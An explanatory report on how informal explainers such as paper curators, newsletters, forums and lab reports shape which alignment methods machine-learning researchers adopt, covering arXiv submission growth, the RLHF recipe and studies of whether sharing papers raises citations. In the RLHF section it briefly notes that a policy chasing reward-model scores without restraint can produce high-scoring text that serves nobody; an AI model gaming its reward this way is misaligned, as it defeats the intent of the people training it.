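# How informal explainers shape which alignment methods machine-learning researchers adopt

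## Who are the informal explainers, and how does a new alignment method reach its users?

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. Researchers usually announce a new one in a preprint, a paper they post publicly before or without peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other specialists, who judge its soundness and importance and recommend whether to accept it. Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv, a free server launched in 1991. CERN Courier (2026) describes it as the main channel for circulating physics, mathematics and computer science papers before review. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check each submission for scholarly form, originality and the right subject category, but they do not referee it or give authors feedback on the science.

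Many researchers first learn about a new method from a post, newsletter, recorded lecture, forum thread or tutorial with code rather than from the preprint. Informal explainers are the people and outlets that present research in these ways, outside reviewed venues. How much they influence the choice of methods is hard to establish, because a good method would probably attract both explainers and users even if the explainers had no influence.

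### More papers than anyone can read

Demand for explainers starts with the volume of new papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled over the first eight years and nearly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions averaged about 1,350 a day across all fields and brought arXiv's staff and moderators almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page listed a total of 2,980,812 submissions as of March 2026.

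Growth has been fastest in AI, though reports differ on how many fields shared it. Avasthi (2026) and 闻乐 (2026, in the Chinese outlet QbitAI) both report that submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026), at the news site 404 Media, gives the same figure for computer science as a whole. But *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that computer-science submissions in January to October 2026 were up 36.5 per cent on the same months of 2025, so the sixfold rise almost certainly applies only to the AI category. Alignment papers also appear under machine learning and computational linguistics, so even the sixfold figure probably overstates the growth in what an alignment researcher has to scan.

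On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris, who calls the rule a stopgap, says that before AI tools there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies to the submitter and not to every author of a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. In the first month under the cap arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy by, but submissions have not fallen so far.

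Other recent arXiv rules also address the volume of submissions. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, as Gault reports, and since May authors can be suspended for a year if their paper contains unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Neither rule involves testing whether a method works. arXiv's computer-science section also now accepts review articles and position papers only after outside peer review, as The Decoder reported. This affects explanatory writing directly, because a review article is the formal counterpart of an explainer. A quick survey of a new technique now probably has to appear somewhere else.

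### Who does the explaining

Curators select and share papers and add little explanation. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) searched X (formerly Twitter) for accounts that share new preprints, post about papers regularly, do not focus on self-promotion and have a large audience. Only AK and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 distinct papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273. AK also shared 65 per cent of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so their selections are not really independent. Half of the shares came within 24 hours of a paper's appearance on arXiv, which is hardly enough time to test a training method, and 95 per cent came within a week.

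Crowds also curate research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a feed called Daily Papers, where users vote for preprints they find notable. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the feed for 35 months and found that it includes about 2 to 3 per cent of arXiv papers. The median paper gets 13 votes, while a paper at the 90th percentile gets 52. This skew shows only that attention is concentrated. Du and colleagues take it as evidence that votes separate high-impact work from the rest, but it could also arise if voters mostly followed earlier voters.

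Software has started to do some of this sorting. Chen and colleagues built a tool that multiplies a paper's relevance to the reader's topic by a score for the reputation of its best-known author. In a test on 10,386 new papers, those with an author the tool could identify were twice as likely to reach the top tenth of early citations. Citations reflect an author's fame as well as a paper's quality, a bias that Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is stronger evidence that the tool can predict citations than that it can identify good papers.

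Some researchers write newsletters and tutorials alongside their own work. Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and maintains a free online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). He says he wrote the textbook because important topics in the field had no canonical reference. He also worked on TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source code bases for training models, and on several of the models that made the textbook's methods popular. His explanations therefore draw on practical experience, but the explanation, the code and the model are not independent endorsements of a method.

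Video makers often start from the same material. In the slides for his March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert announces a full course for his YouTube channel that uses the textbook's chapters as its syllabus.

Forum authors write for readers who can reply in the comments. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, has a reference page called *Distillation & Pedagogy*, edited by Raemon. It says a healthy field needs people who make ideas easier for newcomers as well as people who find new ones. *Distillation and research debt*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares an essay about explaining that the post's writer had already been sharing with others.

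Finally, laboratories explain their own methods. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said on its website that it had used the methods of its earlier model InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Lambert's textbook still quotes that sentence as the record of how ChatGPT was trained. Other companies post long technical reports on arXiv under a collective name such as "Kimi Team". Chen and colleagues' tool raises the scores of such reports by a quarter and lowers them more slowly as the reports age, on the grounds that large engineering reports stay useful as references for longer. Outsiders can seldom check these reports in full because the developers of the most complex models have not released complete training details.

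### The argument for explaining

The essay that people share on both forums is *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), published in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Chris Olah helped to found. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra maintenance that quickly written code needs later. Olah and Carter argue that a research field builds up a similar debt when people publish results and nobody works to make them easy to understand, so each newcomer has to do that work alone.

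Olah and Carter compare the effort of explaining research with the effort of understanding it. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each explains their own work once and has to understand the work of about N colleagues. Each therefore spends a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding one colleague. Suppose a hasty write-up takes a day to write and a day for each reader to understand. In a field of 100 people, everyone spends about 101 days. If ten days of careful writing cut each reader's time to half a day, the total falls to 60 days per person. In a group of ten, the same care raises it from 11 days to 15. The case for explainers therefore gets stronger as a field grows. Where nobody explains, Olah and Carter expect people to protect themselves by specialising until the field fragments.

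They think researchers rarely write obscurely on purpose but have little incentive to explain ideas simply. Such work offers no clear career path and few role models, and colleagues do not count it as a real contribution. They also think a field cannot hand the job to less skilled writers, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery did.

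The essay offers argument and experience but no measurements. Olah and Carter note that Olah's posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total. A mistake in such a post also reaches all those readers. And if explaining transforms an idea, what readers learn may differ from what the original researchers tested. *Distill* invited corrections through GitHub, the code-sharing site, and Lambert does the same for his textbook, but this relies on readers noticing errors and reporting them.

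### The method at the centre: RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. It is a good example of what an explainer has to get across, because the idea is simple but the procedure is complicated. In the recipe Lambert describes, which became standard with InstructGPT in 2022, developers start with a model that has learnt only to continue text. They train it on roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, after which it answers a question instead of continuing the text of it.

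Next they collect preference pairs. Lambert's lecture uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." One response says the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing. The other, which an annotator would presumably prefer, says people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely.

From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). It treats the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B as

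P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent and a lead of two gives about 88. Training adjusts the scores until the annotators' actual choices come out as likely ones. For InstructGPT this stage used 33,000 prompts.

In the last stage the model under training, now called the policy, answers a fresh set of prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The scores are only a stand-in for what people want, however, and a policy that pursues them without restraint can end up with text that scores well and serves nobody. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model,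 the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The whole objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), again over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy has become twice as likely to give as the reference model contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. With β at 0.1, that response loses about 0.07 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from.

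Training code can't average over every possible response, so it estimates the KL term from samples. There is more than one formula for this estimate, and a programmer may well turn to a tutorial for that kind of detail.

### From preprint to released model

A new method in this family tends to reach its users through the same groups of people, though not always in the same order. The authors post a preprint. Moderators confirm that it looks like research and belongs in its category, but this check does not establish that the derivation is correct or that the experiments would give the same results if repeated. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a flood of low-quality submissions can now delay good papers by days or weeks.

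Curators often share a link to a new paper within a day, based on whether they find it interesting. An explanation takes longer and can involve much more scrutiny, since a writer who reworks a derivation line by line may find a gap in it. No editor requires this checking, so how much of it happens depends on the writer, and readers usually cannot tell from the finished post whether it was done.

Somebody then writes code that others can install. This step changes the most for users, who can now choose the method by name in a library without reading the paper. The library's maintainers can check that the code runs and that the reward rises during training, but code with a wrong formula can pass both tests.

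A released model is a new method's first trial by people with their own data and their own reasons to want a good result. They compare the model with others on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. But a benchmark score reflects the whole training recipe, not only the method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert recalls that the breakthrough DPO models all depended on finding a lower learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes. A method can look mediocre for months because of one badly chosen setting, or excellent because of a good dataset.

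Weissburg and colleagues observe that preprints often circulate for months before official publication and that many papers are out of date by the time of the conference. People may therefore decide whether to use a method before peer review, the only step at which independent specialists have a duty to assess the argument. Reviewers read the manuscript, question its claims and score it, usually without rerunning the experiments.

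### Noticed, cited, used

A new method can be noticed, cited or used. It is noticed when researchers see it, and shares, views and votes record this. It is cited when other papers refer to it. It is used, or adopted, when it appears in other people's code, experiments or released models. A paper can collect hundreds of votes without gaining any users, while a method in a popular library can have thousands of users who never cite it. These outcomes can also occur months apart. The DPO preprint appeared in May 2023, but Lambert finds no clearly influential model trained with it until that autumn.

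Much of the available data doesn't clearly measure any one of these outcomes. Du and colleagues tracked keywords among the reinforcement-learning papers in the Daily Papers feed. RLHF appeared in about a quarter of them in mid-2024. By early 2025, about 65 per cent mentioned group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The topics people wrote about changed quickly, but a paper may mention GRPO because its authors trained with it, because they compared something else against it, or because everyone was talking about it. The feed also includes only papers that somebody had already selected. Attention can fade quickly too, as the median topic took eight months to reach its peak share of the feed and one month to lose half of it. Chen and colleagues argue that citations, which build up over months and years, arrive too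 late to help anyone decide what to read now.

Researchers fall back on research taste, their sense of which problems and methods are worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues define it as a judgement "formed before any results exist" about which questions deserve sustained effort. A field has taste too, which shows in the problems that supervisors suggest and reviewers find natural. An explainer who writes every week about one kind of problem and never about another could shift the field's taste without persuading anyone to use a particular method.

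## Does sharing a paper online cause more people to cite it?

Papers that people discuss online tend to collect more citations. Researchers have found this link in fields from ornithology to urology, though it is not always strong. *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a meta-analysis in which the correlation between tweets and citations was close to zero. Even a strong correlation would not show that sharing a paper brings it citations, since people are more likely to both share and cite an important, timely paper. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) calls this explanation "good papers are good". Because quality is a confounder, researchers need to compare shared papers with equally promising ones that nobody shared.

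### A newspaper strike

David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, used a 1978 strike at the New York Times to study whether the newspaper's coverage of articles from the New England Journal of Medicine led to more citations. According to a press release (UCSD, 1991), he began with articles from 1979 and compared those the newspaper had covered with others of the same type in the same issue of the journal. The covered articles received 73 per cent more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

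The strike let Phillips test whether the extra citations came from publicity or from the journalists' skill at picking articles. From August to November 1978, the newspaper stopped selling copies, but its staff still chose medical articles to write about and printed a reduced "edition of record". The public could not read this coverage. If the journalists were only picking papers that would have done well anyway, their choices from those months should also have gained extra citations. Phillips compared those choices with articles the journalists had passed over and concluded that selection could not explain the gap, so the publicity itself must have brought the citations.

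The design is clever because articles were still selected for coverage, but the coverage had no audience. However, three months of one journal contain few covered articles, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for the chosen ones. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a review of the benefits of open publishing, describes the study as small and the evidence on news coverage as tentative. The 73 per cent may also include the effect of coverage in other media, since Phillips noted that many of them followed the newspaper's lead in choosing stories.

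Researchers can't arrange another strike, so *How do the media report cancer research?*, a study of the BBC's website, compared the citations of papers the site covered with the number typical for their journals. This comparison is weaker because it accounts for the journal, but journalists may still pick the best papers in each issue.

### Two curators and their matched papers

Weissburg and colleagues faced the same problem with AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the two curators on X whose posts they collected. They tried to match each shared paper with another from the same year and the same conference or journal, with the same open-access status and a similar number of authors. They also matched on the total citations and h-index of both the first author and the most prominent author. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The ninth and last characteristic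 was topic. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a program paired the papers whose numbers were closest. Weissburg and colleagues found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared, about three quarters of each curator's total.

The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matched controls. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their controls. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The abstract says the shared papers had two to three times the median citations of the controls, which is accurate for Komatsuzaki (2.6 times) but too high for AK (1.7 times).

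The paper lists some of its pairs of matched papers, and a few are convincingly similar. One p pairs a study of whether language models know when they are inventing references with a paper on finding evidence for language models' answers. Other pairs are less alike, such as a paper describing Microsoft's worldwide system for scheduling AI workloads and one on a platform for machine learning on tiny devices. Both concern infrastructure, but one could expect the first to get more citations even if neither AK nor Komatsuzaki had posted about it.

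Weissburg and colleagues knew that matching could miss such differences, so they added a second check based on peer-review scores. They reasoned that a post on X should not change a paper's review score, but hidden quality should raise both its score and its citations. Any gap in scores between shared and unshared papers would therefore reflect hidden quality, and they could subtract that gap from the gap in citations. Statisticians call an outcome used this way a negative control.

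For the calculation, Y is 1 if a paper's citations exceed a chosen threshold and 0 if they do not. N does the same for its average review score. The estimated effect of sharing is

[average Y − average N] for shared papers − [average Y − average N] for unshared papers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 shared papers are highly cited and 55 have high review scores, while 40 of 100 unshared papers are highly cited and 50 have high review scores. The effect is then (0.60 − 0.55) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The formula subtracts the 5-point gap in review scores, which is treated as a difference in quality, from the 20-point gap in citations, leaving 15 percentage points as the effect of sharing.

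In the real data, before this correction, sharing was associated with a rise of 19 percentage points in a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half, 16 points for the top quarter, and 9 points for the top tenth. The correction made all three estimates smaller, but they remained positive, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that sharing does least for the most highly cited papers. That is true in percentage points, but the proportional effect may be largest for those papers, since only one paper in ten can be in the top tenth and a 9-point rise is very large relative to that.

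### How far the matching can be trusted

The author figures came from Semantic Scholar, a search engine that reports them as of the day of the query. For older papers that was years after the post, so the author's total already included any citations the post had brought. Matching on that total pairs a shared paper with one whose author reached the same figure without that help and was probably better known to begin with. This flaw would more likely shrink the measured effect than inflate it. The results also hold when Weissburg and colleagues leave the author figures out, although that version doesn't account for fame at all.

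The review scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Weissburg and colleagues could use them to correct for hidden quality in only 939 of their 7,222 pairs, or 13 per cent, where both papers had scores. Within those pairs, the shared and unshared papers scored about equally well, which counts against the idea that the curators simply pick better papers. The citations of this subset also resembled those of the full set.

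Hype is harder to correct for, because the formula works only if hidden factors raise review scores and citations by the same amount. Excitement about a topic or a famous laboratory might add 15 percentage points to a paper's chance of being highly cited but only 5 to its chance of a high score, because reviewers also look for missing experiments and at many conferences do not know who the authors are. The formula would then remove 5 points and wrongly attribute the other 10 to sharing. Reviewers may also have seen the post, since curators often share a preprint before its review. If the post made them more generous, the formula would subtract part of the effect it is meant to measure. The first error would overstate the effect of sharing and the second would understate it, and the data do not show which is larger.

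Weissburg and colleagues left institutions out of their nine covariates because the affiliation data was too messy. This is probably the most serious gap, because a paper from a leading company gets publicity of its own and often comes with a model or code that others will want. The researchers accept that without a randomized trial they cannot be sure the posts caused the difference. The posts probably bring some citations, but fewer than the ratios of 1.7 and 2.6 suggest.

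If sharing a paper does cause more people to cite it, it matters whose papers get shared. AK shared papers by Sergey Levine most often (85), followed by Furu Wei (82) and Jianfeng Gao (71). Komatsuzaki shared papers by Luke Zettlemoyer most often (31), ahead of Quoc Le (28). Wei and Zettlemoyer are in the top five on both lists. These researchers publish a lot, and 85 papers is less than 1 per cent of what AK shared, so the lists alone do not prove favouritism.

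From 2018 to 2021, the American share of AI papers in online repositories fell slightly and China's rose, but both curators kept sharing mainly papers with American affiliations. Some of this comes from how Weissburg and colleagues counted, because researchers abroad who work for American companies may be counted as American, and many papers had no known affiliation. About 80 per cent of the first authors whose gender could be guessed by software were men, close to the 77 per cent among new computing PhDs in the United States. A later section considers whether such habits also narrow the topics that researchers work on.

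### Any tweet at all, in two fields

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) asked what happens when anyone tweets a paper, not just unusual accounts like AK and Komatsuzaki. They gathered 18,113 computer-science papers, mostly from leading conferences, and 501,766 physics journal articles, but used only a tenth of the physics articles because their computers could not handle them all. They counted each paper's citations over its first five years. Their citation data ended in 2022, so the estimates cover papers from 2017 or earlier.

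They used a "doubly robust" method, which combines two models. The first predicts a paper's citations from whether anyone tweeted it and from characteristics such as its venue, subfield, date and authors' records. It can estimate how many citations a tweeted paper would have received without the tweet. The second uses the same characteristics to predict how likely a paper was to be tweeted. They used its predictions to correct the first model's estimates.

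Suppose the second model estimates that a paper nobody tweeted had only a 20 per cent chance of going untweeted. About one in five papers like it would go untweeted, so it has to represent all five. If it received 40 citations where the first model predicted 30, a simple version of the correction treats the first model's predictions as too low for papers of this kind and gives the error of 10 five times its normal weight. The final estimate is sound if either model is right, provided that no important confounder is missing from both.

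By this method, a tweet added 44.4 citations (give or take 8) to a computer science paper and 6.9 (give or take 3.5) to a physics paper. Relative to the average paper in the field, that was a gain of 58 per cent in computer science and 29 per cent in physics.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. The method needs tweeted and untweeted papers that resemble each other, and only 2,929 of the computer-science papers had no tweets, against 13,564 that had at least one. The second model also separated the two groups almost perfectly. Given one paper from each group, it assigned the tweeted paper a higher probability of being tweeted 97 per cent of the time in computer science and 99 per cent in physics. This is probably partly because Bagchi and colleagues controlled for the total number of followers of everyone who tweeted the paper, which is always zero for an untweeted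 paper. When the predicted probabilities are this extreme, an untweeted paper with a 1 per cent chance of going untweeted is counted as a hundred papers, so a few unusual papers can change the result a lot.

An appendix gives the estimates from the first model alone as 11.9 extra citations in computer science and 2.0 in physics, both less than a third of the headline figures. A reader can probably conclude from the study that tweeted papers are cited more than their measured characteristics predict, and that the difference is larger in computer science, but probably can't rely on the figure of 44.4.

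The timing also has two possible explanations. In computer science, the estimated gain grew from 1.5 citations in the first year to 14.0 in the fifth, while in physics it stayed between one and two a year. Bagchi and colleagues think word of mouth keeps building in computer science, so that one citation leads to others. But most people who see a tweet see it within days, and the gap would also keep widening for years if people had tweeted papers that were going to be influential anyway.

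In the same dataset, 78 per cent of the computer-science papers from 2022 had at least one tweet, so having a tweet no longer sets a paper apart as it did in 2017. Any effect now presumably depends on who posts it.

In *Twitter and citations*, Chan, Önder and colleagues (2023) tried another way around the confounder. They studied VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research in short columns. Whether a column appears on a weekday or at a weekend may affect how much people tweet about it, but should have no bearing on the quality of the research. Using this difference in timing, they concluded that at least one tweet raises citations of the underlying paper by 16 to 25 per cent, though both figures are significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. If timing changes tweets and tweets change citations, timing should also be related to citations. Yet they report finding no such relation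 and, oddly, treat this as reassuring. The relation might be too weak to detect, but in that case the data provide little evidence about the effect of tweets either.

### Leaving the choice to chance

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which papers to share online. With enough papers, the shared and unshared groups should be alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Several medical journals have run such trials on their own papers.

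The most striking result, from a trial by Jessica Luc and colleagues, is also the most disputed. They randomly assigned 112 articles on heart and chest surgery to be tweeted or not. Luc tweeted four articles a day for two weeks, and a group of colleagues retweeted them to a combined following of about 53,000. After one year, they reported, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations each and the others 0.7. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, rebuilt the dataset from a list of the articles and reported a much smaller gap in The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020). After a median of 2.4 years, the tweeted articles had 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. The list also included 16 editorials and 3 reviews, which the trial's rules excluded.

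Luc and two co-authors replied that they stood by their data, that Davis had measured at a different time, and that they did not have to share the dataset with strangers. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, then compared the groups year by year and found no citation advantage for tweeted articles at any point. In his data, both groups averaged 1.5 citations after the first year. Trevor Branch pointed out in the comments that citations only accumulate, so a difference in timing can't explain the discrepancy. Davis would have to have measured later than Luc to get 1.5 instead of 0.7 for the untweeted articles, but earlier to get 1.5 instead of 3.1 for the tweeted ones. The two sets of results can't both be right, and as long as the original data stay private, the figures of 3.1 and 0.7 are poor evidence that tweeting increases citations.

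The largest medical trial covered 694 articles in the journals of the European Society of Cardiology. The investigators reported 12 per cent more citations for tweeted articles, with a confidence interval from 8 to 15 per cent. Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, obtained the data and repeated the analysis. The original used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Citation counts vary far more than that because a few papers are cited very often, so the method makes the result look much more certain than it is. With a model that allows for the extra spread, Davis got almost the same estimate, 13 per cent, but an interval from −5 to 33 per cent. The tweets in this trial also gave readers free access to the article for 24 hours, which may itself have increased citations.

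Three other trials used small journal accounts. Tonia and colleagues promoted public-health articles on a blog, Twitter and Facebook at three points after publication and found no significant difference in downloads or citations after at least two years. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* (Betz, Giordano and colleagues, 2023) tested four tweets per article from a cardiology journal's account. The tweets increased online attention but not citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (Vieli, Battilana and colleagues, 2024) tested a single post per article. Even visits to the articles' web pages did not rise, so hardly anyone can have followed the link.

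Branch and colleagues wanted a test closer to ordinary use. They were eleven scientists with large Twitter followings, and each took one life-science journal. Every month for ten months, a random-number generator picked five new articles from each journal. The scientist tweeted the first in their usual style, with a picture and a short summary, and did not tweet the other four. That gave 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted articles had twice as many tweets as the controls and slightly more citations, but the difference in citations was not significant.

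| Trial | Articles shared / not shared | Followers | Citations of shared against unshared articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luc and colleagues, surgery | 112 in all | about 53,000 combined | 3.1 against 0.7 as reported; 5.5 against 4.9 in Davis's reanalysis |
| European Society of Cardiology | 694 in all | over 90,000 (in 2023) | 13% more (−5% to 33%) in Davis's reanalysis |
| Tonia and colleagues, public health | 65 / 65 | 403 on Twitter at the start | 4.11 against 3.65; 16% more (−12% to 54%) |
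| Betz and colleagues, cardiology | 80 / 82 | 416 (in 2023) | 26% fewer (−48% to 6%) |
| Vieli and colleagues, neurosurgery | 89 / 88 | 3,471 (in 2023) | 5.35 against 7.09 |
| Branch and colleagues, life sciences | 110 / 440 | 15,257 per account on average | 8.6 against 8.0 (Web of Science); 13.4 against 12.0 (Google Scholar) |

### Can both kinds of evidence be right?

Sample size explains part of the conflict. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to detect a true increase in citations of 12 per cent, the Google Scholar figure, and 770 to detect the 7 per cent in Web of Science. Vieli and colleagues planned their trial to detect one extra citation per article, assuming that counts had a standard deviation of 2.35. The actual standard deviations were 7.4 and 12.1, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect of that size. These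 trials found no detectable gain, but they could have missed a gain of about 10 per cent. Branch and colleagues claim more than their data support when they say the literature seems resilient to attention gaming.

A large sample does not prove the observational studies right, though. With thousands of pairs, Weissburg and colleagues could detect a small effect of sharing, but a small remaining difference in quality within the pairs would show up just as clearly as a difference in citations.

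Audience size matters too. Each tweet by Branch and colleagues led to about 18 clicks on the article. Roughly one click in 13 would have had to lead to a citation to produce the 1.4 extra citations in Google Scholar, which is unlikely even if other people's tweets added some readers. If one reader in a hundred goes on to cite the paper, 18 clicks produce about a fifth of a citation, which no trial of this size could detect, while an account that sends a thousand readers produces ten citations. The trials loosely fit the idea that larger audiences bring more citations. Of the three that used small journal accounts, one found slightly more citations for the shared articles and two found fewer. The three with the largest audiences all show small gains, if we use Davis's figures for the two he reanalysed. But the estimates are uncertain enough that this pattern could be chance.

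Who follows an account probably matters as much as how many people do. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers usually have as many followers among the general public as among scientists, and the public does not write papers. People who want to see every new machine-learning preprint are much more likely to be writing one themselves, and they can post it within weeks. The gap that Bagchi and colleagues found between computer science and physics suggests that fields differ, even if the exact figures are open to question.

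Finally, the trials and the observational studies measure the effect on different papers. Most of the trials used articles picked at random from nearly everything the journal published, including many that few people would ever want to cite. AK and Komatsuzaki choose papers they find interesting, and a post may do much more for a paper that readers would value if they knew about it. Vieli and colleagues suspect this too. In an earlier comparison without randomization, articles that their editors had picked by hand got more views. But hand-picked papers might also have done well without being shared, so both explanations predict more views.

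The trials make it hard to believe that one post from an ordinary scientist's account doubles a paper's citations. They are much weaker evidence about the biggest curators in machine learning, because none of them involved machine-learning papers. A direct test would take little effort. AK shared nearly 160 papers a month during the period Weissburg and colleagues studied. If AK made a longer shortlist and chose at random which papers to post, the test would pass 330 shared papers in a little over two months. It might need more papers than a trial in the life sciences, because a few machine-learning papers receive enormous numbers of citations and other accounts would share some of the papers left out. Even so, we would probably learn more from a year of such posts than from all the matched comparisons.

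Studies of newer platforms have mostly measured what attention predicts. *GitScholar* (2026), a dataset that links AI papers to reactions on GitHub, reports that adding those reactions to a strong academic baseline improved the precision of early citation forecasts by 12 percentage points. The reactions were about as informative as the authors' reputations. On Hugging Face's Daily Papers, Du and colleagues found that papers combining topics in unusual ways received twice the median number of votes. Neither result shows that a reaction or a vote causes a citation. The second suggests another confounder, since an unusual mix of topics may attract both votes and citations.

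### A citation is not a user

Even if a good trial showed that a post brings a paper ten more citations, it would be unclear whether anyone had trained a model differently. Researchers also cite methods to fill out a list of related work, to report beating them, or to correct a mistake in them.

Bagchi and colleagues also examined what Semantic Scholar calls highly influential citations. Its software tries to identify the citations that matter to the citing paper, using features such as the words before a citation and the section it appears in. The researchers expected tweets to have less effect on these citations, but the estimated gain in computer science was 68 per cent, if anything larger than the 58 per cent for citations in general. Tweets may lead to serious engagement with a paper, or people may tweet papers that others would have engaged with seriously anyway. The label doesn't distinguish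 between these explanations or show whether anyone ran the method.

Code gives more direct evidence of which methods researchers use. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) covers papers at five leading machine-learning and computer-science conferences from 2021 to 2025. Papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without, but this may be because stronger teams are more willing to release their code. The same paper counts how many code repositories acknowledge another repository, usually because they borrow or adapt its code. That number has hardly changed in three years, while the number of new papers has risen steeply. Acknowledgements also leave out people who use a method through a library without citing it. Finding out whether a curator's post changed what these people do would require comparing their training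 scripts from before and after it.

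## What happened when the press and social media covered unreviewed biomedical papers?

Biomedicine offers the best evidence on what happens when unreviewed research reaches a large audience. Before 2020, news outlets rarely covered biomedical preprints. Coverage surged when COVID-19 arrived, and researchers could measure the change because services such as Altmetric track mentions of papers in news stories and tweets. Machine learning had no comparable sudden change, since its researchers had relied on preprints for years.

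Biologists came to preprints late, partly because journals resisted the practice. In the early 1960s the US National Institutes of Health began sending unreviewed papers to groups of researchers. The scheme ended in 1966 after editors refused to publish papers that had already circulated, according to *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints*, a survey of authors who use the biology server bioRxiv. bioRxiv opened only in 2013, and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, in 2019.

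Journalists had their own reasons to avoid preprints, which lack a journal's reputation and press office. *Making science public* (Fleerackers, Chtena and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how reporters use openly available papers, found that reporters often picked studies by the journal's reputation and relied on the press releases and advance notices that large journals send out.

### How much attention preprints received

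*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) compared 10,232 preprints about COVID-19 with 34,271 on other subjects, all posted to bioRxiv or medRxiv between January and October 2020. News outlets covered 28.7 per cent of the COVID-19 preprints and 1.0 per cent of the others.

Both groups in this comparison were preprints, so the gap shows how much the topic mattered, not whether the press preferred unreviewed work. Other figures suggest the press had no such preference. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024), in *Stark Decline in Journalists’ Use of Preprints Postpandemic*, tracked 92 outlets that regularly cover research. In January 2021, a year into the pandemic, preprints made up 4.5 per cent of the research those outlets mentioned.

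Van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022), in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined the COVID-19 coverage of four South African news sites from January to July 2020 and found 80 articles that mentioned a preprint. They report this as 3 per cent of 2,684 articles, but only 426 of those articles referred to COVID-19 science, and 80 is nearly a fifth of that number. Preprints made up a larger share of the scientific literature on COVID-19, which Fraser and colleagues put at about 35 per cent at the end of April 2020 and 25 per cent at the end of October. This rough comparison gives no sign that reporters favoured preprints over reviewed papers.

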